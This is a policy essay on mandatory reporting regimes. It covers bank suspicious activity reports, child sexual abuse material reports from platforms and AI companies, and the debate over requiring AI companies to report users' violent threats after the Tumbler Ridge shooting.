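An American bank must generally file a suspicious activity report on transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something is wrong. Casinos, securities firms and money transfer businesses file them too. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps them in a database that investigators can search. Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they look suspicious.

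According to Takáts, the government introduced suspicious activity reports in 1996 and deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that money launderers couldn't learn exactly what to avoid. The vagueness also leaves banks unsure what counts as suspicious.

A bank that fails to report suspicious activity can be fined heavily. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) lists fines in the years after 2001 ranging from $24 million for Arab Bank to $80 million for ABN AMRO. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $1.3 billion in penalties against three companies, including TD Bank. Regulators don't fine banks for reporting honest customers, and federal law protects banks from lawsuits by those customers. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

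Reporting can even protect a profitable relationship with a customer. BuzzFeed News, which investigated a large leak of these reports, described a loophole that lets banks report a suspicious payment and then process it anyway, with little risk of prosecution. Bank examiners may add to the pressure to report. According to *Testimony of Greg Baer*, which put the banking industry's case to the Senate in 2018, examiners grade banks on things they can count, such as alerts and reports filed, and don't know which reports helped to catch anyone.

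Most reports from large banks begin as software alerts. In 2018, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 of its members. The survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*, found that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Several alerts can lead to a single report, but these banks clearly dismissed a great many. They were far from the extreme case in Takáts's model, in which a bank that fears punishment reports everything.

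Dismissing an alert after investigating it saves a bank little money, however. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the costs of 11 banks in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). It put the cost of a suspicious activity report at $300 to $18,000, with about 83% spent on monitoring and investigating alerts. At the largest bank, a report cost $1,325. If the average split applied there, an analyst who was still unsure after investigating would save the bank only about $225 by not filing. Banks therefore have a financial reason to generate fewer alerts, but little financial reason not to report a doubtful case they have already investigated.

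### Four million reports a year

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, 8% more than in 2024. The three-month difference in dates can't explain a gap this large, so the reports were probably counted differently for the two totals.

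The long-run growth is much larger than that gap. Annual reports from banks and credit unions grew more than thirteenfold, from 163,000 in 2000 (GAO figures cited by Unger and van Waarden) to 2.19 million in 2025 (Forvis Mazars). Reports from all types of business have roughly doubled since 2018, when ABA Banking Journal (2019) put them at 2.1 million. Some of the growth must reflect more online fraud and more electronic payments, so the totals alone don't show that banks have lowered their thresholds for reporting.

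The ten biggest filers sent about 45% of all reports in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). If two or three of them changed their software settings, the government would notice a difference in the reports it receives.

### Unread reports and useless reports

Investigators follow up only a small share of reports. Among the banks in the industry survey that kept track, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its reports. If that rate applied to all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. According to TaxLive's *Europol report on anti-money laundering framework*, a 2017 study by Europol, the European Union's police agency, titled *From Suspicion to Action*, found that about 10% of reports in the EU were investigated further and that this share had hardly changed since 2006.

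A report can be useful even if nobody follows up with the bank, though critics often treat the other 90% or 96% as waste. An investigator may search the database for a suspect's name, find a second bank account in a report from three years ago, and never contact the bank that filed it. The bank would count that report as not followed up.

Tax investigators seem to use the reports largely in this way. FinCEN reported that only 11.7% of the criminal investigations the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in fiscal 2025 began with a filing from a bank or other business, and most of those filings were suspicious activity reports. But the database held at least one filing on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases the IRS opened. In GAO's survey of six federal agencies, more than 72% of staff who worked on criminal cases had used such filings between 2015 and 2018.

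These figures measure how many investigations involve a report, not how many reports help an investigation. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes, including those on financial crime, terrorism and corruption, add up to about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that named people under investigation, or about 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies also use the database, and some of the remaining reports will matter in future cases, but most probably never will. BuzzFeed News's sources said that most reports are never read.

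The government doesn't know how many reports are useful. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports. In 2021, Congress ordered the Justice Department to publish yearly figures on how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied them. FinCEN instead cites a survey in which 91% of users called the data valuable, though it warns that few people responded. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that investigators will always value more information, especially when someone else pays for it.

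The Dutch central bank found that banks' checks can be "burdensome" even for customers who pose little risk, according to AML Intelligence's *Compliance at Dutch banks can be a burden for customers, watchdog finds* (2025).

### Do bigger fines make reports worse?

Takáts predicted that very high fines would lead banks to file so many weak reports that the government would catch fewer criminals, and he found American data consistent with this. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year before the September 2001 attacks and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, though estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly flat. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

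This evidence is suggestive, but it has no comparison group. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001. Suspicious activity reports also cover many crimes besides money laundering, such as fraud by a bank's own staff, so a report could lead to a conviction that Takáts's figures leave out.

Unger and van Waarden compared the United States with the Netherlands, where fines were small. The maximum was €150,000, and most cases that reached a prosecutor between 2002 and 2007 ended in a penalty of between €175 and €11,250. In 2005 the Dutch gave banks more freedom to decide what to report. Reports from everyone except money transfer firms then fell by half in two years, from 50,631 to 25,093. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit judged 48% of banks' reports in 2007 to be truly suspicious. In the United States,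 reports rose over the same period while convictions fell.

The Dutch result is weaker than it looks. Total reports rose if money transfer firms are included, because Western Union and MoneyGram had come under the reporting duty. The government also raised the threshold for reporting certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced banks' reports even if their judgment hadn't changed. Fines were low both before and after 2005, so they can't explain why reporting fell that year, though they may help explain why Dutch banks felt able to use their new freedom to report less. DNB, the central bank, later said that banks' reports had "risen sharply" as they worked harder to comply with the law.

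The Italian study by Gara and colleagues is a better test because it has a comparison group. It followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, and inspectors visited 325 of them. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports in the quarter after the visit than similar banks that had no visit. The effect came mainly from inspections that ended in disciplinary action, which could be as mild as a letter of reprimand.

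Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk in each report from 0 to 5. About half of all reports received a 3 or higher, and inspections did not significantly change that share. The extra reports were therefore not measurably worse, which points to better detection rather than fear.

After an inspection, the share of reports that banks marked as high-risk rose by about seven percentage points, but the government's ratings showed no clear improvement. The researchers suggest that the banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to look more diligent. The second explanation would support the worry that a company reporting defensively will mark doubtful cases as urgent.

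The study doesn't rule out excessive reporting under harsher penalties. A typical bank in the sample filed only two reports a quarter, and a letter of reprimand is much milder than an American fine of $50 million. Italian penalties may have been moderate enough to improve reporting while American ones were high enough to make it worse. That would be consistent with Takáts's model, but nobody has run a comparable test on American banks.

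A badly drawn rule can flood an agency with reports even if companies don't fear punishment. For some years, Dutch firms had to report transactions simply because they involved a country on an EU blacklist. Couvée reports in *Dutch FIU Overwhelmed by Blanket Reporting of Funds Tied to High-Risk Nations* that this produced roughly 358,000 filings in a single year, which overwhelmed the intelligence unit, and that fewer than 1% contained possible evidence of a crime. The government decided to scrap the rule. A law that made AI companies report every conversation mentioning a particular poison would probably fail in the same way, even if the fines were low.

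### Cutting low-value reports in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators told American banks that they could do less. A bank does not have to file a report merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to the $10,000 limit, unless it has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the limit. It also does not have to write down why it decided against filing, or carry out a separate review after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued.

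The guidance on the $10,000 limit could affect many alerts. Structuring, which means splitting up cash deposits to stay under the limit, accounted for 18% of alerts at the banks in the 2018 industry survey that sorted alerts by type. But the guidance didn't change the penalties for filing too little, which can include huge fines, so a cautious compliance officer may go on filing as before.

It is too early to see an effect in the yearly totals. Fiscal 2025 ended before the guidance came out, and calendar 2025, which set a record, included less than three months under it. *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*, by the law firm Sidley, reports that FinCEN credits deregulation with saving businesses $10 billion. That figure covers more than suspicious activity reports, and it doesn't show whether investigators lost anything useful.

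Raising the dollar threshold for reports would have a more predictable effect. GAO cites a FinCEN estimate that doubling it from $5,000 to $10,000 would have reduced suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. Doubling the threshold for cash reports would have reduced their number by 65%. Investigators opposed both changes because they expected to lose leads. Cutting cash reports seems safer, since law enforcement looked up only about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's search portal between 2014 and 2023 (RegReport, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024).

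### Names, payments and text

A bank knows far more about its customers than most AI companies know about their users. When someone opens an account, the bank collects their name, address, date of birth and tax number, and often their occupation and how they expect to use the account. This lets it notice when a student is receiving $40,000 a month. An AI company may have only a user's email address and a conversation.

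Knowing who the customer is also makes a weak report more useful to the agency that receives it. The Dutch intelligence unit matched reports against police, tax and social security records, so an expensive jewellery purchase by someone with a very low income stood out. Police can't run the same check on an anonymous chatbot account until they find out who owns it. Unger and van Waarden warn that combining records this way intrudes deeply on privacy, and chatbot conversations are often more intimate than bank statements.

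Users sometimes state their intentions outright, which gives an AI company one advantage over a bank, which has to infer a crime from a pattern of payments. But those payments have already taken place, whereas most people who write something violent to a chatbot will never act on it.

Timing may matter more than any of this. A report about a shell company can still help an investigator who searches for the owner years later, but a report that a man plans to kill his former girlfriend this month is of little use to her unless someone reads it this month. A follow-up rate of 4% may be tolerable for bank reports, but for credible threats of violence it would mean police were ignoring nearly all the warnings they received.

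## What has the duty to report child sexual abuse material done to platforms' reports?

The American duty to report child sexual abuse material already applies to AI companies, and experience under it supports part of the theory of one-sided liability. In 2025 Amazon filed more than a million reports about images in its AI training data, and over 99% of them were false alarms. Many police complaints, however, are about reports that may well be true but contain too little information to act on.

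### From a match to a police force

Many reports begin with hash-matching. By the end of 2025, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives the reports, had shared 12.1 million hashes, or digital fingerprints, of abusive images and videos with 78 companies. Its analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

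A match can still be wrong, because platforms commonly use fingerprints that survive cropping or compression, and the software looks for close matches rather than identical ones. Someone has to choose how close a match must be. A loose setting catches altered copies of abusive images, but also harmless pictures that resemble them. Matching also can't find an image that nobody has catalogued, so companies need a classifier for new ones.

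The company sends its report to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and passes the report to the police there. Within the United States, many reports go to one of 61 regional task forces, which investigate the case, send it to local police or set it aside (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, 2024). But in 2025, only 9% of reports concerned users in the United States, while 77% concerned users abroad. NCMEC couldn't locate the users in the other 14%.

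### What the AI companies have reported

OpenAI's reports have risen steeply. The 2024 figures below come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, and the later figures come from OpenAI.

| OpenAI's reports to NCMEC | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
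| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Part of the first jump seems to reflect a change in how OpenAI divides content among its reports. Reports rose 79-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the content in them rose only 23-fold. OpenAI also says it may file several reports about the same user or file, and that it counts follow-up reports on the worst cases separately.

Reports can rise 23-fold without abuse rising as much. If a company's users double and the share of them who upload pictures also doubles, it will find about four times as many abusive files, even if each uploader is no more likely to upload them. A new classifier also finds files that matching had missed. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures represent only a level of reporting, not how common a crime is.

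Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) breaks down the company's reports by method. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or a child at imminent risk, which leaves 254 unexplained. The classifier's reports are probably the most likely to be wrong, because nobody had already confirmed that those images were abuse material. Neither company's count shows how many of its reports were correct.

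National totals for AI are even harder to interpret. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025 it first gave 1.5 million and later "more than 400,000", apparently because Amazon had withdrawn most of its reports. The remaining reports include about 182,000 that NCMEC describes as offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse images. In about 145,000 of those, the user had put an abusive file through an AI tool without typing a prompt (NCMEC, *The Work Never Stops*, 2026). A further 133,000 didn't contain enough information to show how AI was involved. Companies also mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026).

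### Amazon's million false alarms

Amazon scans public web data for known abuse images before using the data to train its models. In 2025 it removed 1,098,047 possible matches and reported them all. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, or 0.4%, and Amazon retracted the rest. Amazon (2026) gave these figures in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

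The software's error rate was low. Amazon says it scanned "billions" of items. If that means two billion, the software wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. But it found only about two abusive items per million items scanned, so wrong flags outnumbered correct flags by 250 to one.

"We intentionally use an over-inclusive threshold for scanning," an Amazon spokesperson said, and the company believed it had over-reported to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). This sounds very like defensive reporting, though a company might be just as cautious out of conscience.

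Amazon apparently used the same loose threshold to decide what to delete from training data and what to report. That threshold makes much less sense for reporting than for deletion, where removing a harmless picture by mistake has almost no effect on the model.

The law alone can't explain Amazon's reporting, because its rivals faced the same fines. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also scan training data. Google and OpenAI have reported what they found, while Anthropic said it had made no such reports. Companies other than Amazon filed a total of about 12,000 reports on training data in 2025. One-sided liability allowed Amazon to over-report, but it didn't lead the others to do the same.

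These false alarms probably did less harm than a million reports about users would have. They named no suspects, so nobody lost an account or was visited by the police. Amazon also filed them through a separate account, which presumably let NCMEC set them aside together. But the 4,376 true reports were mixed in with them. NCMEC told Amazon that it could do nothing with the reports, because they contained almost no information about where the images came from. Amazon supplied web addresses for the confirmed images, where it had them, only after the review. NCMEC could then try to have those images taken down. Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

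### What happened when the duty grew

The REPORT Act extended the duty to cover trafficking and enticement in 2024, which allows a rough comparison of reports before and after the change. Platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. Enticement reports reached 1.4 million in 2025, about two and a half times the 2024 figure.

Trafficking can hardly have become twelve times as common in two years, so reports rose faster than the harm, as the theory predicts. NCMEC welcomes the increase as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies used to leave unreported. Researchers in Western Australia could test a similar claim by counting confirmed cases, but NCMEC's figures don't include confirmed cases, so nobody can work out how many of the extra reports were correct.

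Many of the platforms' reports appear to have been poor. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC found "consistency and quality issues" with nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports on enticement and trafficking, many of which the police couldn't pursue. NCMEC had similar complaints about more than 143,900 enticement reports from Snapchat.

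Meta (2026) disputed NCMEC's account of its reporting but agreed that the REPORT Act had helped cause a surge in reports, which made it harder for police to decide which to read first. Meta's expanded scanning of Instagram in 2025 also produced many duplicates for a time. In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a label for less serious sexual messages so that these would no longer go straight to the task forces. A coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway until Meta noticed it in January 2026. Fixing the error cut the number of Meta reports reaching the task forces, excluding reports of abuse images, by about 45%. Some of the overload therefore came from bad sorting rather than too much reporting. But Meta also plans a "broader recalibration" that will send the task forces fewer low-priority reports, which suggests that it had been sending more than they could use.

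Police may be unable to act on a classifier's prediction, even if it is correct, when the report doesn't explain the basis for it. Meta had this problem, and other AI companies could easily have it too. Meta reported some sexual conversations because a classifier predicted that a user who claimed to be an adult was a child, but the reports didn't explain why. Police told Meta that they couldn't get a judge's permission to request more records on that basis, and that they had too few people to check on every child in person. Meta has since added to its reports an explanation of the technology, the users' profile texts and at least 30 messages from each conversation, in case the child mentions their age.

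### What the police can use

NCMEC calls a report actionable if it contains enough information for the police to work with and doesn't concern a viral image that many people have already reported. In 2022, only 49% of reports were actionable. For 2025, NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as actionable ("referrals") and 4.5 million as not ("informational"). These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, so some must be counted twice, but probably about 80% or more were actionable. The share rose partly because Meta began combining its reports of the same viral image in 2024.

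A report may be right about the abuse but lack the information police need to identify or locate the user. In 2025 only 4% of Grindr's 111,000 reports contained any location. Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, filed 2,838 reports, none with a usable location. More than 90% of the 135,000 reports from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were at first unusable because they contained so little about the user. xAI later resubmitted all of its past reports with more information, after NCMEC complained to its sister company, X Corp. American law lets companies decide what information to include, so a nearly empty report protects a company from a fine about as well as a full one.

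The police also struggle to prioritize complete reports. Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including police, prosecutors and platform staff, and concluded that volume was only part of the problem. Two reports may each show that a man uploaded one known image. Investigating one may turn up nothing more, while investigating the other may reveal that the man is abusing a child, and an officer can't tell from the reports which to investigate first. Estimates of the share of reports to the task forces that lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. One officer estimated that 3.8% of the 2022 reports in his state had led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed with sexual images.

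Poor reports can also lead police to stop reading good ones. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, testified in a lawsuit against Meta that at one point about two-thirds of the task forces had declined to accept the company's tips because their quality was so poor. Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, reports that the tips included repeated memes and cases in which a hacker had used someone else's account. This is probably the best evidence for the prediction that receivers miss true cases when there are too many reports, since some of the declined tips must have been real, though nobody has counted how many. NCMEC limits the damage by picking out the most urgent reports itself, more than 53,000 in 2025.

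Police outside the United States judge the reports by their own countries' laws. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and found nothing criminal under German law in roughly 48% of them. That share overstates the companies' mistakes if it includes reports of images that are illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published in 2022. The police confirmed abuse material in 20% of them and classed 11% as false alarms, which leaves most of the reports in neither group.

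Senator Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC had told him that all eight had made their reports more useful to police. Roblox had said that it would change its reporting threshold to send fewer reports that nobody could act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* (2026). NCMEC and Roblox were both addressing the senator who was running the inquiry, so their statements may be somewhat generous. Still, companies seem able to improve their reports a good deal in a short time when someone asks about quality rather than quantity.

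### Files that nobody has opened

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If Congress ordered companies to scan their users' files, a court might treat the companies as government agents and the scans as warrantless searches. Courts generally exclude evidence obtained that way, so the order could let some abusers go free. This helps explain why American law requires companies to report the abuse material they find but not to look for it.

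In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Ackerman* that NCMEC, though formally a private charity, is a government body or an agent of one. NCMEC therefore can't safely tell platforms what to look for, and it hesitates to put best practices in writing, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024). Platform staff who are new to this work have to learn from larger platforms or industry groups. Some reports probably lack detail because the staff who wrote them never learned what a good report contains.

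In 2021, another appeals court decided in *United States v. Wilson* that police need a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company has already viewed it. Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and no employee had opened them. Other appeals courts have allowed police to open a file that matches a known image, so whether police need a warrant depends on where the case is heard.

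If nobody at a company views its matches, the company saves money and spares its staff from seeing horrible pictures. But then NCMEC can't open the files either, and many police forces get a warrant before opening a file that may turn out to be a meme. Having a person look first would catch many false alarms and make the report quicker to use. The ruling gives a conscientious company a reason to do this, but a careless company loses nothing by skipping it, because the police do the extra work that an unopened file creates.

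Human review doesn't prevent every mistaken report. In 2022 the New York Times described the case of a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse wanted to see them before a video appointment. His phone copied the pictures to Google, where a classifier must have flagged them, since nobody could have catalogued them beforehand. Google has people check such flags, but the pictures may well have looked like abuse to a reviewer who didn't know the medical reason for them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police searched his data under a warrant and concluded he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

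### Do companies look less?

Total reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Souras, testifying for NCMEC, linked the drop to Meta combining its reports on viral images. But Coffren (2025), also of NCMEC, told the Senate that reports had fallen by seven million even after allowing for this. She attributed the remaining drop to a few platforms reporting less and to end-to-end encryption, which prevents companies from reading their users' messages.

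This fits the prediction that companies will search less if their duty depends on what they know, but the timing gives little reason to blame the law. An internal Meta document, read out by a witness at the New Mexico trial, shows that people at the company already expected it to lose access to messages in 2018, six years before the REPORT Act raised the fines. Customers also have good reasons to want private messages, so a company might encrypt them even without a duty to report.

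Large companies mostly do search for child sexual abuse material, but it is less clear whether small ones do. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report it, but only just over 300 filed any reports in 2025, and five of those sent more than three-quarters of all reports. Some of the companies that filed nothing will have had nothing to find, and others probably never looked.

A company can also search for abuse material but keep very little information about what it finds. According to NCMEC, a representative of Amazon's AI division said that its systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the associated user. This design may protect people's privacy, and training data often comes without names attached. But the company can then meet its duty to report without giving the police anything to investigate.

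### Images and words

Possessing an abusive image is generally a crime, whatever the owner intended, so a reviewer mainly has to decide what the picture shows and whether the person in it is a child. This can be difficult with a 17-year-old, and the San Francisco case shows that context sometimes matters, but many images are clear. Once analysts have classified a file, software can recognise copies of it. In 2025, more than half of the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC were duplicates.

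There is no database of known threats to match messages against, as there is for child sexual abuse images. A thriller writer and a stalker may send the same words, so clearing one message doesn't show that an identical one is harmless. The reviewer also has to predict what the sender will do, whereas an abuse image is itself evidence of a crime that has already taken place.

Companies have had trouble reporting text even under the present duty. Meta's and Snapchat's reports of enticement drew some of NCMEC's strongest complaints about quality, even though enticement is a legally defined crime. Police often needed only one more fact in those cases, the age of the other person in the conversation, and 30 messages might reveal it. A longer transcript is less likely to show whether a man who writes about killing someone intends to do it.

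## What would a duty to report violent threats to the police produce?

OpenAI faced this problem in June 2025, when its software flagged a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who was describing scenarios involving gun violence. Van Dort recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees looked at the conversations and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people, six of them children, at her home and her former school, and then killed herself.

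Politicians, prosecutors and lawyers have argued ever since about whether the law should compel companies to report such users. A duty would probably make companies file several times as many reports as they do now, and most would be about people who were never going to hurt anyone.

### The report that OpenAI did not make

The classifier worked in this case and its flag reached human reviewers, but at the last of its four decisions OpenAI chose not to call the police. It reported users only if they posed "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, and its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. A more sensitive classifier would have made no difference, because OpenAI would still have needed a lower threshold for calling the police.

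Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting, and Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened to legislate if the company didn't change its approach. OpenAI wrote to AI Minister Evan Solomon that it had already changed its protocol for violent cases "over the past several months" and would keep strengthening it. The company said it would have reported the account under the new protocol. It also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

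In April 2026 OpenAI still described its published test for reporting a user as an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but the user no longer had to specify a target, a method and a time to meet it. A company can evidently lower its threshold considerably while keeping nearly the same wording, so its published policy is a poor guide to how many people it will report.

No law required the change, and it is hard to say how much of it was due to legal pressure. Bad publicity, the ministers' threats and the prospect of lawsuits all came within a few weeks of each other, and the letter's reference to "several months" suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting.

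Outsiders also can't judge whether the reviewers made a bad decision or a reasonable one that turned out terribly. OpenAI has refused to give the conversations to the provincial government (Weichel, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). It is also asking a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

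Even the full conversations would not show how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned. Suppose it banned 1,000 accounts that year for equally alarming messages, and one of those users went on to kill. A rule broad enough to require OpenAI to report that user to the police would also have required it to report the other 999.

### The lawsuits

Victims' families have filed dozens of claims against OpenAI in California, where it is based. Some of the newer suits allege that employees recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies this, Bond reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

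British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. "One telephone call to the RCMP [the federal police] could have prevented the tragedy," the province wrote in its filing. It wants damages to help pay for the recovery, including a new school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the Guardian.

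No court has tested any of these allegations. OpenAI has asked to have dozens of the families' claims dismissed, arguing that a Canadian court should hear them because they involve local policing, mental-health treatment and gun regulation.

The suits could affect reporting even if OpenAI wins. The plaintiffs rely heavily on the claim that staff recommended a call to the police, so any such recommendation is now a legal risk for a company that rejects it. To reduce that risk, a company might report every user whom any reviewer wants to report, or it might discourage reviewers from writing their recommendations down.

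### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported since

The only count since the change is OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in a quarter. There is no earlier figure to compare it with, so it is unclear whether the new criteria increased referrals.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, Rijo notes, it linked to news reports about one case in Brazil and one in Florida. The company picked those two out of 200, and they don't show how the others ended. It hasn't promised to include outcomes in its coming safety report.

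OpenAI seems to initiate most of these exchanges. Governments sent it only 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, according to the company, far fewer than the number of referrals it made in the following three months.

In August, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reported a user to San Francisco police over conversations that allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have Amodei "in his sights". He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police did not detain or charge him, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

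If he was joking, the report was a false alarm, but it is hard to fault, because almost any workable threshold would include a man who says he has a rifle and names his target. Catching real threats therefore means accepting some false alarms, which a company could avoid only by ignoring explicit threats.

### Arguments for a duty

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the shooting. He said companies should not decide on their own whether to report such concerns, and called for national rules on when they must contact the police. His attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). If that led to a criminal offence of failing to report, companies' liability would become even more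 one-sided.

In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante argues for a reporting duty on grounds of accountability. She wrote it for CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, though the views are her own. Banks must report suspicious payments and health professionals must report some dangerous patients because, she argues, society doesn't trust them to set their own standards when a mistake could kill people. AI companies have no such duty, so she expects their incentives to "continue to favour inaction".

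This was probably true in June 2025, when staying silent carried little legal risk. It is less convincing now that OpenAI faces dozens of claims over one missed case and has already loosened its criteria.

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, signed by 21 American prosecutors, including all five district attorneys in New York City. The prosecutors asked the companies, among other safeguards, to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. This request is milder than a legal duty. They also complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

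The letters include the option of a crisis team. An unnecessary visit from a mental health worker usually does less harm than one from armed officers, so a company could reasonably refer people to crisis teams on weaker evidence, although these teams can't search a house for guns.

Van Dort, writing for a student-edited law journal at the University of Minnesota, proposes a full legal duty modelled on the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material. Companies would have to send a tipline the content that their algorithms flagged as a serious threat, and a panel of experts would decide which reports to send to the police. Van Dort argues that this would relieve companies of difficult decisions and the liability that comes with them.

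The proposal would also move the reporting threshold back to the flagging stage. OpenAI's reviewers now dismiss flags that turn out to be fiction or anger, but a flag alone could trigger the proposed duty. Most flags are wrong when the harm is this rare, so the panel would need to be large. Van Dort also concedes that a duty might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it isn't clear that the threat is credible and imminent. A law that applied only to clear threats might not have required OpenAI to report that case.

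### Arguments against

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, expects that a duty to report would lead companies to err on the side of caution and flood the police with ambiguous reports. He thinks AI companies are in a worse position to judge what to report than banks or doctors. Professionals who assess threats consider a person's intent, capability and inclination, and they rely on psychiatric history, criminal records and access to weapons. An AI company has only the conversation, so the police would have to gather the missing context themselves.

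The police in Tumbler Ridge already knew much about the attacker. Officers had been called to her home several times over her mental health, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also taken guns from the house, which were later returned to their lawful owner. Diab concludes that the people closest to her knew far more than OpenAI did.

These facts can also support a duty to report, because the company didn't know about the guns and the police didn't know about the conversations. A report that meant little on its own might have looked much more serious to an officer who had been to the house. Still, the police knew a great deal and the shooting happened anyway, so one more warning eight months earlier might not have stopped it.

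Diab also considers a triage body between the companies and the police, like the Canadian agency that screens banks' reports. He thinks it would reduce over-reporting but would still have to judge people from fragments of text. He would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with the companies, with help from the police and mental health experts.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks the main danger is surveillance. Nearly everything people write now passes through some technology company, and he sees no good reason why a duty that covered chatbots would leave out email. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he proposes that instead of a duty to report, companies should have to publish their criteria for escalating a case and how many reports they make each year. Bill C-34 mostly takes this approach. If a company's criteria proved too strict,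 Geist would want the government to develop uniform ones.

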